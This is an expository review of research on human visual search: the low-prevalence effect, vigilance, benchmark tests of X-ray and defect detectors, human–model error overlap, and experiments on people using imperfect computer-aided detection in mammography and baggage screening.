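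Researchers still disagree about how much each threshold contributes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation for the effect in moving displays. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, describe an experiment by Hout and colleagues in which nobody could stop early and slips of the finger were very unlikely, yet people still missed more of the rare targets. Slips explain part of the effect in some tasks, because people who have pressed "absent" hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it again before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people caught many of these errors when they could correct their last answer.

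The best evidence that people sometimes find a rare target and then reject it comes from experiments that changed the instructions. In one by Taylor and colleagues, described by Becker and colleagues, people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of answering "present" or "absent". The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and people often picked the real target. The effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked whether the chosen item was a target.

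A stricter criterion can produce misses on the scale that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found. A person with a d′ of 2.5 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) misses 11% of targets and raises false alarms on 11% of target-free images. If c rises to 0.7, the person misses 29% of targets and the false-alarm rate drops to 3%. When 1% of images hold a target, this person would make the fewest total errors by raising c to about 1.8, which means missing 72% of targets. This is a bad policy for bag screening only because missing a bomb is worse than searching a bag needlessly.

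### The pooled evidence, and what feedback does

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a target prevalence between 1% and 30% with one near 50%. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect by the standards of psychology. The difference in sensitivity (d′) was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), which is compatible with either no change or a small loss of sensitivity when targets are rare.

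The direction of the criterion shift is about as well established as any finding in this field, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are the more likely reason. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions, because the original publications did not report enough data.

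Shifts were 0.97 standard deviations larger (interval 0.08 to 1.86) in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right than in experiments without feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that no target was present, which repeatedly reminds the searcher how rare targets are. Feedback summarized after each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

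Such feedback is rare in workplaces, so Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect there. They cite experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, in which people became reliably more cautious about rare targets only when they received feedback. The blood-cell experiments included experts, who behaved the same way.

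Radiologists and screeners may still be affected by low prevalence, because they know that targets are rare without being told after each image. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from experience and expectations from instructions affect search differently, and professionals have plenty of both. Real prevalence is also lower than in nearly all the pooled experiments, most of which used 2% to 5%, and the shift grew with the gap in prevalence. Airport screeners do get some feedback from planted images of weapons, but they learn from it that a target was present, whereas most feedback in a low-prevalence experiment confirms that there was no target.

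### Second targets and unexpected ones

A person who has found one target is more likely to miss another in the same image, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. Li and colleagues give three explanations from earlier work. The searcher may be content with the first find and stop. The searcher may start looking for more of the same kind, so that someone who has found a bottle looks for bottles and misses a knife. Or keeping the first target in mind may use up attention needed for the rest of the search. These causes need different remedies, since telling people to keep searching helps only those who stopped.

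Some targets are easy to miss even when no other target is present, because the searcher has only a loose idea of what they look like. For example, a radiologist checking for pneumonia should also report any other important finding, such as signs of cancer. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, tested a laboratory version of this task. Twelve people searched at once for specific pictures, such as one particular shoe, and for broad categories, such as any animal. When the broad targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific ones. The gap closed only when broad targets were four times as common as specific ones. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* also found that people missed broadly defined targets more often. Finding one target did not make them worse at finding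 the next, so the two problems are separate and can occur together.

Objects that nobody has mentioned are even harder to find. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans and put a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was far bigger than a nodule, but 20 of the 24 did not report it, and most of those 20 had looked straight at it. Li and colleagues point out that what clinicians miss in practice is more often a finding they know might turn up, and is seldom as strange as a gorilla.

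People can recognise things that no detector has learned, but the gorilla experiment suggests that they don't do so reliably while looking for something else. A detector trained only on nodules would have no label for the gorilla either.

### Time on watch

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators detected less as their watch went on, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. In the laboratory, he had people watch a pointer move in small steps round a blank dial and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these as time passed. Later researchers have found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many tasks, but they still disagree about its cause. Some think sustained attention is tiring and uses up a limited resource, while others think monotony lets the mind wander.

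A related dispute is whether the decrement reflects a drop in the watcher's sensitivity (d′) or only a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that either could lower the hit rate, and that the usual tasks produce too few false alarms to tell them apart.

Suppose a watcher with a true d′ of 4 becomes more cautious, so that c rises from 0.5 to 1. The hit rate falls from 93% to 84%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. In 100 target-free trials, the most likely number of false alarms is zero in both cases. A rate of zero makes d′ infinite, so researchers commonly count half a false alarm instead, which here gives a rate of 0.5%. The calculated d′ then drops from about 4.1 to 3.6, although the watcher's ability hasn't changed.

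*The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review of 75 years of research, describes how Thomson and colleagues tested this idea. People watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged creatures. One group also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. d′ appeared to fall over time when the researchers calculated it from all the words, but when they used only the targets and lures, d′ stayed steady and only the criterion changed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports a similar view, that people respond more cautiously as their motivation and effort decline.

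People may also miss targets because they briefly stop attending to the display. Such lapses should make them miss obvious targets as well as faint ones, whereas a stricter criterion for reporting a target makes them miss mostly faint ones. An experimenter can therefore look for lapses by including a few targets that nobody awake should miss. Incentives might correct a criterion that is too strict, but someone who has stopped looking needs a break or a recording to play back.

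Mackworth's results apply more directly to watching live camera feeds than to reading X-ray images or mammograms. Wolfe points out that signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while an X-ray image or a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Kunar and colleagues cite clinical research suggesting that people reading mammograms may show no decline in performance over time.

### What reduces the misses

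Attempts to make people search more slowly or more thoroughly have mostly failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. In the experiments that Becker and colleagues review, the effect persisted when people were forced to wait before answering, and when they were shown, as they searched, which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not shrink the effect.

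Li and colleagues tried to guide people's eyes round the display with a jumping dot and then with a moving square, but neither reduced misses. Putting a box round every letter did reduce them, mainly for faint targets that people otherwise missed repeatedly, but it slowed the search. In another experiment they cite, a checklist that made people answer separately for each type of target also reduced misses and slowed the search considerably.

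Making targets seem more common helps people find rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes seven changes that Wolfe and others tried in 2007. Only one raised the hit rate for rare targets: short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also raised false alarms.

Becker and colleagues spread such trials one at a time through the task. Students searched 250 displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. In one version, the researchers added 50 displays at random points, each containing a T, and circled the T in red after the student answered. These "probes" raised the share of displays with a target to 25%. With the probes, students also found more of the ordinary targets, and spreading the probes out worked about as well as showing them in a single burst.

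However, when students looked for both T and O and every probe contained a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. Eye tracking showed that students with probes looked at about as many letters as before, but looked first at those that resembled the frequently probed target, which may explain the result. Airports already plant test images in a similar way. If the same holds for X-ray images, planting mostly guns would help screeners find guns but do little to help them find explosives. People might see different weapons as similar enough for the benefit to extend from one kind to another, but nobody has shown this yet.

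False alarms did not rise in these experiments, so Becker and colleagues suggest that probes may improve d′ rather than shift the criterion. But false-alarm rates were only 1% or 2% to begin with, so these experiments have the same problem as the vigilance experiments. In a search for breast cancer, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases with known targets did no better than having two people screen the images.

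False feedback mainly changes the criterion. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had pasted in. After each block, some participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, regardless of their actual results. They missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback and raised more false alarms, with no significant difference in d′. Telling participants that they were also raising too many false alarms eliminated the reduction in misses, but false alarms still increased. An employer who wants staff to use a laxer criterion would do better to ask them to than to give them false feedback.

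Experiments that reward people for finding rare targets have had mixed results. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had people search for three targets of differing prevalence. When the rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer, although prevalence still affected performance more than the points did. In one of the earlier studies they cite, paying people to find rare targets restored detection, but two others found contradictory results. Outside the laboratory, an employer can pay people for the targets they find but cannot penalise misses that nobody knows about. Misses on planted images can be penalised because the employer knows the target is there.

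The effect of appeals to motivation depends on the task. In Kunar and colleagues' experiments, a signed pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses in mammograms.

Kunar and colleagues say that a second searcher reduced the effect in the 2007 experiments, but Becker and colleagues say it didn't. A later experiment found fewer misses when two people read each mammogram. The gain may be smaller than it would be if the two people's errors were independent, because both know that targets are rare, so both need strong evidence to report one and tend to miss the same faint targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues mention that misses also fell when each person looked for a different type of target.

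### From students to professionals

The criterion shift probably carries over to professionals. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in its size between novices and professionals, or between letters, baggage and medical images, though they could not assess searches for shapes. However, a hospital cannot use students' miss rates, such as 30% of Ts, to estimate how many tumours its radiologists miss.

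Professionals have seen thousands of normal images and know where targets usually appear, whereas students search for targets that they can learn in minutes. Kunar and colleagues used only four different cancers, chosen so that people without training could recognise them on sight. Such targets suit a study of criterion and motivation, but they leave out much of the difficulty that makes radiologists look at a lesion and pass over it. Students also risk nothing by missing a target, and the experiment on medical importance suggests that this matters.

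Realistic prevalence is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. If three in every 1,000 mammograms show cancer, a student would have to read nearly 7,000 to come across 20 cancers.

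## Tests of detectors alone, and whether they miss what people miss

A detector that takes a tenth of a second per image could read those 7,000 mammograms in about 12 minutes, without tiring or coming to expect that the next one will be clear. Engineers test detectors on benchmarks, public collections of images in which people have already marked the targets. Detectors are easy to compare with each other on benchmarks but harder to compare with people, because few benchmarks include people's results on the same images.

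### How the tests work

In an X-ray benchmark, the scoring program compares the rectangle a detector draws around each item with one drawn by a person. It divides the area the two rectangles share by the total area they cover. A mark usually counts as correct if the result is at least 0.5 and the detector names the item correctly. Precision is the share of marks that are correct, and recall is the hit rate. Lowering the detector's threshold for marking an item raises recall and usually lowers precision. Mean average precision (mAP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over all kinds of item. A perfect detector has an mAP of 100.

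An mAP of 90 does not mean that the detector finds 90% of weapons. It is also a poor measure of false alarms on harmless bags. Some test sets contain no harmless bags. In OPIXray, a set of images of knives and scissors, every image has at least one forbidden item.

In tests on manufactured parts, engineers usually train the detector only on images of sound parts, because defects are too rare and varied to collect in large numbers. The detector then scores how far each new part departs from those images. The usual measure of performance is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random defective part gets a higher score than a random sound one. AUROC is given here out of 100, so guessing scores 50.

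### Forbidden items in bags

Cani and colleagues tested ten detectors on six collections of X-ray images in July 2025. The best detector had an average mAP (mean average precision) of 82.6 across the collections, and the worst had 73.4. Scores varied more between collections than between detectors. The highest score was 92.8 on OPIXray but only 65.3 on EDS, which tests each detector on images from a scanner that was not in its training data. Detectors did better on large objects than on small ones, and better on dense metal than on plastic bottles and drinks cartons. Three add-ons designed for X-ray images made a standard detector worse.

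Overlapping objects lowered detection scores less than deliberate hiding did. On OPIXray, a standard YOLO detector scored 87.7 when little or nothing covered the item and 85.2 when other things covered it heavily or completely. On PIDray, another of the six collections, the same detector scored 91.1 on images with one forbidden item and 79.7 on images where somebody had hidden the item on purpose. All ten detectors scored between 11 and 20 points lower on the images with deliberately hidden items.

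Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, might recognise kinds of item for which these detectors have no label, because their training covers many other objects. So far the results on bags are poor. Wen, Gao and colleagues (*OneFocus*, 2026) trained such a model on 28 kinds of contraband, and in June 2026 it scored an mAP of 18.5 on PIDray. Detectors trained on PIDray's own images reach about 90. A newer YOLO detector scored only 9.4 in the same comparison as the vision-language model, so most of the gap between 18.5 and 90 probably comes from training on PIDray's images rather than from the type of model. The general models that Wen and colleagues tried were small, so a leading model might score higher.

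Detectors may do better than people at finding distant targets in poor images. Zhang, Martino and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization*, studied how well people find faraway landmarks among buildings, trees and clouds in infrared images. They suggested that AI would be most useful in long-wave infrared, where they expected it to detect distant targets more accurately than people.

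### Defects in manufactured parts

Harder tests showed that defect detection was further from solved than earlier scores suggested. INP-Former, a detector from 2025, scored an AUROC of 99.7 on MVTec AD, a standard collection of 15 products and materials. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, confirmed that score. They then retrained the detector on MVTec AD 2, a harder successor with eight kinds of product, and it scored 63.4. If the detector's scores for sound and defective parts follow bell curves of equal spread, these AUROCs correspond to a d′ of roughly 3.9 and 0.5. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would then find about 99% of the defects in the first collection and 12% in the second.

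A detector that scores 99.7 can still miss defects. Liang and Osorio Rivera set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of the defect-free parts in MVTec AD. Only 63.6% of the 250 images with the smallest defects scored above it. These images show products that differ in difficulty, so defect size may not fully explain the misses.

Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, tested 19 detectors on photographs of shiny metal parts with tiny gouges, nicks and inclusions. They trained each detector separately on three groups of photographs with different colouring. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over sound and defective parts. One detector, CFlow, scored 86 on the first group, 17 on the second and 72 on the third. PatchCore, a popular design, scored 82, 50 and 82.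 Each test set had only 10 to 21 defective images, so some of the variation is chance, but a factory choosing a detector from the first group's results could have made a bad mistake.

### General models on defects

MMAD, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs of products, includes scores for people. *AD-Copilot* (2026) reports that experts scored 95% on whether a product has a defect, ordinary people scored 87%, and the best model as of March 2026 scored 74%. That model still beat ordinary people on average across all seven types of question, 82% to 79%, because it was good at tasks such as describing defects and analysing products. But an inspector has to spot a defect before describing it. *InspectorGPT* (2026), a specialist model from August, also scored 74% on whether a product has a defect.

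Newer general models do better. In July 2026, *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) reported results for Gemini 3 on two parts of MMAD. The model scored at least 86% on the MVTec images and at least 76% on the other part for each of five types of question, including spotting a defect. It is therefore probably better than the specialists at spotting defects, though these images may be easier than the rest of the benchmark. However, *MMR-AD* (2026) found in April that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were very poor at showing where a defect is.

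### A new scanner, a new product, a new lamp

Lighting varies more in MVTec AD 2 than in the older collection, but this accounts for only roughly 4 points of the 36-point drop from 99.7 to 63.4. In Liang and Osorio Rivera's results, the detector scored 68.2 under regular lighting and 64.2 in underexposed photographs of the same products. *SPARC* (2026) points out that two benchmarks also differ in their products, defects and overall difficulty. Harder products and defects presumably account for most of the remaining drop.

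A fair test of moving a detector to a new setting keeps the task the same and changes the equipment. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested medical-imaging models on scanners from a different manufacturer. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (2021) also changed the scanner, using software that looks for dividing cells in scanned tissue slides. Liang and Osorio Rivera instead changed the products, applying a version of INP-Former trained on another collection.

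| Change | Task | Measure | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner maker | Chest X-rays, first training set | AUROC | 91.7 | 80.1 |
| Scanner maker | Chest X-rays, second training set | AUROC | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| Slide scanner | Dividing cells | F1 | 68.3 | 35.9 |
| Products | Defects, MVTec AD | AUROC | 99.7 | 69.2 |
| Products | Defects, VisA | AUROC | 98.9 | 51.5 |

On VisA, a collection of 12 complex products, the unadapted detector performed close to chance. The two chest X-ray rows are more worrying for a hospital, because the same kind of model lost 12 points in one and 2 in the other. The study of dividing cells also measured how different the new images were in the detector's internal representation, and this difference had almost no correlation (0.04) with the detector's performance on them. So the buyer of a new scanner cannot rely on this measure to predict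 the loss, and needs to test the detector on local images that contain real targets.

Smaller changes can also lower detectors' scores. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures, and popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 points. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), artificial disturbances such as noise and blur lowered the AUROC of six detectors by 17 to 42 points, while real changes of camera angle, lighting and background lowered it by 2 to 12. The two tests used different products, but artificial disturbances seem to be a poor guide to the size of real losses. A detector can also get worse over time without being moved. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) notes that the look of a normal product changes gradually as tools wear,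 the weather changes and new batches of material arrive, whereas benchmarks mostly simulate sudden changes.

Some of the loss is easy to repair. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, worked with detectors that compare each part with a stored library of normal images. Adding normal images from the new conditions recovered at least 80% of the lost AUROC, without retraining the part of the detector that analyses the image. For baggage, *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection* (2021) describes detectors trained on the scanner's underlying energy measurements as well as the coloured picture. One detector's average precision for laptops on an unfamiliar scanner rose from 76 to 84.

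### Do people and models find the same searches hard?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave the same computer-generated displays to 1,250 people and to three lightweight Google models from 2025. Both had to decide whether a solid yellow square or cube was present among as many as 255 other shapes. Across 18 conditions (nine types of search, each in a flat and a three-dimensional version), the correlation between people's error rates and the models' was 0.82. Both did well when the target had a unique colour and badly when it shared each of its features with some of the other shapes.

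People and the models went wrong in different ways, however. People took longer over difficult displays, especially before deciding that the target was absent. The models answered at once and favored one answer over the other. In the hardest three-dimensional search, they missed up to 79% of targets and almost never raised a false alarm. In a simpler search, with yellow circles and blue squares, they missed at most 9% of targets but reported one in more than half of the largest target-free displays. Replacing some of those shapes with blue circles made the search harder for the models but easier for people, who could ignore everything blue and had fewer yellow shapes left to check.

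Newer models have largely overcome this weakness, at least in smaller displays. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) had models look for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right half the time, no better than guessing, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. These two also counted up to four Ts almost perfectly, with no sign that finding one made them miss the next. Letters on a white background are far easier to tell apart than the contents of a suitcase, so the result doesn't show that these models could screen bags.

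### The same conditions, or the same images?

A person and a model can struggle with the same searches and still miss different targets, so a correlation of 0.82 across conditions doesn't show that the model would add little to the person. Suppose each misses 2 of 100 targets in easy displays and 40 of 100 in hard ones. Their error rates match perfectly across the two conditions, but in the hard displays they might miss the same 40 targets or 40 entirely different ones. If their misses there are independent, they share about 16, and a second reading under the "either" rule raises the number of hard targets found from 60 to about 84.

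Shared difficulty still increases the overlap. Each of them misses 42 of the 200 targets, and they share 16 of those misses, compared with about 9 if the misses fell at random across all the displays. But the 0.82 does not show how often people and models miss the same target. Zhang and colleagues found one difference within conditions. People missed more targets on the left of the screen and fewer in the centre, while the models' errors hardly depended on position.

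A direct measure has to compare answers image by image and allow for chance. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of images even if their errors are unrelated, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) therefore introduced a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

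In *LAION-C* (2025), which used distorted photographs of objects, κ between people and various models lay between 0.15 and 0.45. People also differ from each other. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, ten people tried to recognise objects, and κ averaged 0.49 over all pairs of people, ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. These results show that a model's errors can differ considerably from a person's, but they don't show that a model makes a better second reader than another person does, because the two experiments used different pictures.

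Suppose a person and a detector each miss 20 of 100 targets. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 4, and the "either" rule would find 96. With a κ of 0.15, both would miss about 6 and the rule would find about 94. With a κ of 0.45, both would miss about 11 and the rule would find about 89. Either result is well above the 80 that each finds alone, though the extra false alarms would offset part of the gain. By the formula for correlated judges, a weaker partner adds less.

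These experiments asked people and models to name objects, not to search for them. In a real search, a radiologist and a detector might both miss a faint tumour because the image holds too little information, which would raise κ. Measuring the overlap in real searches requires many targets. If a person and a detector each miss 10% of targets independently, a test with 100 targets should produce about one shared miss, which is too few to distinguish independence from a moderate overlap.

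### What the scores leave out

Test sets also contain a much higher proportion of targets than real work does, so precision is higher on a benchmark than it would be on the job. Rejects appeared in 9% of Szklarzewski and colleagues' original photographs, but in 20% to 36% of the images in their test sets.

No benchmark score accounts for the consequences of an alarm. A false alarm on a production line may take up a few seconds of an inspector's time, while a false gun alarm from a school camera can bring armed police. Some scores also include performance at alarm rates that no factory would accept. A common measure of how well a detector outlines defects includes every setting at which it wrongly marks up to 30% of the defect-free area. INP-Former scored 54.9 on MVTec AD 2 by this measure, but only 26.7 when Liang and Osorio Rivera lowered the limit to 5%, as the dataset's makers recommend.

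The images in a benchmark also stay the same whatever the detector does. A smuggler can learn what gets through and do it again, and the detector will respond the same way until someone retrains it or changes its threshold. Staff who use the detector also adapt, for instance by no longer trusting it after many false alarms, and only a test of people working with the detector can measure that.

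## Laboratory experiments on searching with an imperfect detector

Psychologists usually study how people adapt to a detector by simulating one. They take images with known contents, decide in advance where the detector will be right and wrong, and add red boxes or written verdicts to match. Volunteers then search the images with or without this help. Because the researchers choose the detector's errors, they can set its reliability exactly and measure how people respond when it is wrong, which is close to impossible at an airport or in a clinic.

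Researchers can compare aided volunteers with unaided ones to find out whether the detector helps people, and with the detector alone to find out whether people improve on its answers. Many experiments include only one of these comparisons, so a team that beats the person alone may still do worse than the detector alone, or the reverse.

### Right marks and wrong marks

Much of this work comes from a laboratory at the University of Warwick. As in the experiment with false feedback, volunteers look for cancers that the researchers have pasted into healthy mammograms, but here some of the mammograms have a red box on them. In one experiment, 20 students looked through 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these, was elsewhere in 20 and was absent from 20. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box. The students missed 6% of the cancers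 inside a box but 29% of all cancers, so they must have missed at least 40% of those with a misplaced box or none.

That figure alone doesn't prove that the boxes did harm, since the students might have missed those cancers anyway. But an earlier Warwick experiment included searches without a detector, and volunteers using the detector missed more of the wrongly marked and unmarked cancers than people searching without it. Drew, Guthrie and Reback found the same kind of harm in a search for the letter T, and it was worse when Ts were rare.

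Even ideal use of a good detector causes some of these losses, as the theory of advice predicts, so they have to be weighed against the gains. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, did this in an online experiment with 645 people. Each person saw 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed a cancer. One group had no detector. For the other groups, the detector correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and it always put a false mark on a quarter of the healthy mammograms.

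None of the aided groups missed significantly fewer cancers than the unaided group. The reduction with the 83% detector would have passed the usual statistical test, but not the stricter one the researchers used because they were making many comparisons. This was also the only detector with which d′ was clearly higher than in the unaided group. The weaker detectors caused about as many misses as they prevented.

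A misplaced box might draw people's eyes away from the rest of the picture, or people might stop looking when the detector marks nothing. The Warwick researchers tested this by replacing the boxes with a short written verdict beside the mammogram. The verdict was right for two-thirds of the pictures. On average, the 152 students still missed more cancers when the verdict was negative or absent, and still raised more false alarms when it was positive. Because there were no boxes to draw their eyes to the wrong place, at least part of the effect comes from how people weigh the verdict.

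### Arrows in a headset

In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 56 students look for an object made of toy bricks in a room that held 48 such objects. Each student studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched the room wearing a headset that overlays graphics on the real scene. Depending on the trial, the headset showed an arrow pointing to the suspected object, a small map with its position, a picture of the target, or nothing. The cues were always right for half of the students. For the other half, a look-alike replaced the target in 17% of the trials, and the arrow or map indicated it.

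Someone who checks *n* similar objects one by one, at *T* seconds each, needs on average

search time = *a* + *nT*/2

where *a* covers confirming the choice and pressing the button. A perfect arrow cuts this to *a* + *T*. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a perfect cue reduced the average search from 10 seconds to 5, and they put *a* at 4.6 seconds. Nearly all the time that remained was therefore for confirming and responding. Confirmation is the step that catches a wrong cue, and with a good arrow it is also almost the only step left to hurry.

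Students chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right, but when it was wrong they correctly reported that the target was absent only 13% of the time. The picture gave no location, so students with that cue had to compare objects carefully. They were slower than with no cue, but right on 80% of ordinary trials and 43% of the traps (57% elsewhere in the paper). Students took 41 seconds on average to reject a wrong arrow, compared with 11 seconds to follow it.

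The arrow was right on 83% of trials. With the two kinds of trial weighted accordingly, students who used it were right about 76% of the time, compared with 65% without a cue. They would have reached 83% by following every arrow. Each student saw only two traps for each kind of cue, so the 13% is a rough figure, but the gap between the arrow and the picture is too large to be due to chance.

A cue can also distract people from targets that it doesn't indicate. Warden and colleagues describe experiments by Yeh and colleagues on military target search. In one, soldiers had a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in a headset helped them more than a hand-held display did when the cue was right, and hindered them more when it pointed to a harmless object. With headset cues, people also detected fewer of the unmarked threats in the scene, including high-priority ones.

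### Is the team better than the machine?

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared aided searchers with the detector alone. Eighteen graduate students judged X-ray images of bags at a simulated metro checkpoint, with nine seconds for each image. Thirty percent of the bags contained a knife, gun, cutter or pair of scissors. The detector judged 70%, 80% or 90% of the bags correctly. Six students worked at each accuracy level, and they knew which level it was.

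Each student judged 100 bags with a simple alarm, which read "Danger" or "Safe", and 100 with a graded alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the detector had lower confidence. The detector also drew a red rectangle round any item it flagged.

With the simple alarm, the students' d′ was higher than the detector's by about 70%, 41% and 11% at the three levels of reliability. These percentages make the worst detector look like the best partner, but mostly because it was the easiest to beat. Zhou did not test the students without a detector and estimates that most of them would have had a d′ of about 2. If that is right, the team gain, which compares the team with the better of the two alone, was negative for the worst detector:

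| Detector's reliability | d′ of detector alone | d′ of students with simple alarm | Team gain, if students alone reach 2.0 | Best possible d′ with a yes-or-no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 | +0.3 | 3.0 |

The last column uses Meyer and Kuchar's approximation for independent errors. By this estimate, the students used the two better detectors almost perfectly, which would be remarkable, because other volunteers have done much worse. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley had people look for a knife in X-ray images of bags with an aid that was right 93% of the time and displayed its result as text. Their performance was closest to the worst-performing strategy the researchers modeled, in which a person who disagrees with the aid in effect tosses a coin. A person and an aid working this way can do worse than the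 aid alone.

Zhou's students may have done better because the red rectangle showed them where to look. A text verdict doesn't do this, and the theoretical limit doesn't account for it. Or their own d′ may have been higher than 2. If it was 2.4, the best possible result with the 90% detector would be 3.2 instead of 3.0, and the students would have done considerably worse with the 70% detector than alone. Zhou also excluded one of the 21 students recruited because his accuracy was lower than the detector's. This favors the team by removing the kind of result that the comparison was meant to find. The paper does not explain why the final number of students is 18 and not 20.

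With the graded alarm, by contrast, the students' d′ at 90% reliability fell to 1.87, well below the detector's own 2.56. A lack of information can't explain this, because "Danger" and "Warning" together covered the same bags as "Danger" in the simple version. A student could have treated the two messages as one and had exactly the simple alarm. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion. The difference between the two alarms was statistically significant at this reliability (p = 0.003), but with six students, one or two who misunderstood the messages could account for much of it.

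At 70% and 80% reliability, the two alarms did not differ significantly. Zhou still recommends graded alarms for weaker detectors, but this recommendation seems to rest more on the students' comments than on their performance. The students also commented on a clearing filter that hid every bag the detector classified as safe. Those with the 70% detector found the filter unacceptable because it would hide nine of every 30 forbidden items. Those with the 90% detector rated it above both alarms, although it would still hide three of every 30.

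In 2019, Deza, Surana and Eckstein ran a similar experiment with a real detector, a Faster R-CNN, and small targets. The better searchers outperformed the detector, but the weaker ones performed worse than it even with its help. Detectors have improved since then, so fewer people would outperform one today.

### When to show the marks

Of the design choices, the timing of the boxes has the best laboratory evidence. In a direct comparison at Warwick, 20 students saw the boxes either together with the mammogram or only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. Seeing the boxes later reduced misses from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. Most of the benefit came from pictures with a misplaced box. When the box was right, seeing it later raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the students were reluctant to give up their first answer.

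Two details make this less convincing. Overall, d′ did not differ, so the students may mainly have become more willing to report a cancer. The researchers also counted any "present" answer as a hit if the picture held a cancer, even if the student was responding to the healthy patch inside the misplaced box. The pictures with the largest benefit are the ones where this could happen.

AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* covered another small study that favoured hiding the marks at first. But Boskemper and colleagues also varied when the aid gave its verdict, and their volunteers used it about equally badly whatever the timing. Showing the marks late probably does no great harm, and it at least makes people search the whole picture once themselves.

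Letting people ask for the boxes worked less well. Warwick students asked for them on only 34% of the pictures. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, though their false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. They were not significantly more likely to ask when the picture contained a cancer, so they seem to have had little idea when they needed help. If a hospital replaced a second reader with a detector used in this way, about two-thirds of its cases would in effect have no second reader.

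### Telling people how good the detector is

Regulators often ask for transparency about AI systems, and stating a detector's accuracy is one way to provide it. In Kunar and colleagues' experiment, half of the volunteers aided by a detector read beforehand what percentage of cancers its red box would highlight. With the 33% and 67% detectors, those who knew the figure raised more false alarms than those who didn't and missed just as many cancers. With the 83% detector, knowing the figure made no difference.

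This is the largest experiment here, but its meaning is debatable. Kunar and colleagues suggest that the information led people to trust the detector too much. They also say that people who heard about a poor detector may have stopped using it, which fits the results better. Among users of the two weaker detectors, those who were informed had about the same false-alarm rate as people with no detector, while those who were uninformed had a lower rate, clearly so for the 33% detector. People may have assumed that a picture without a box was probably healthy, which was usually right, and lost this benefit when they knew how poor the detector was.

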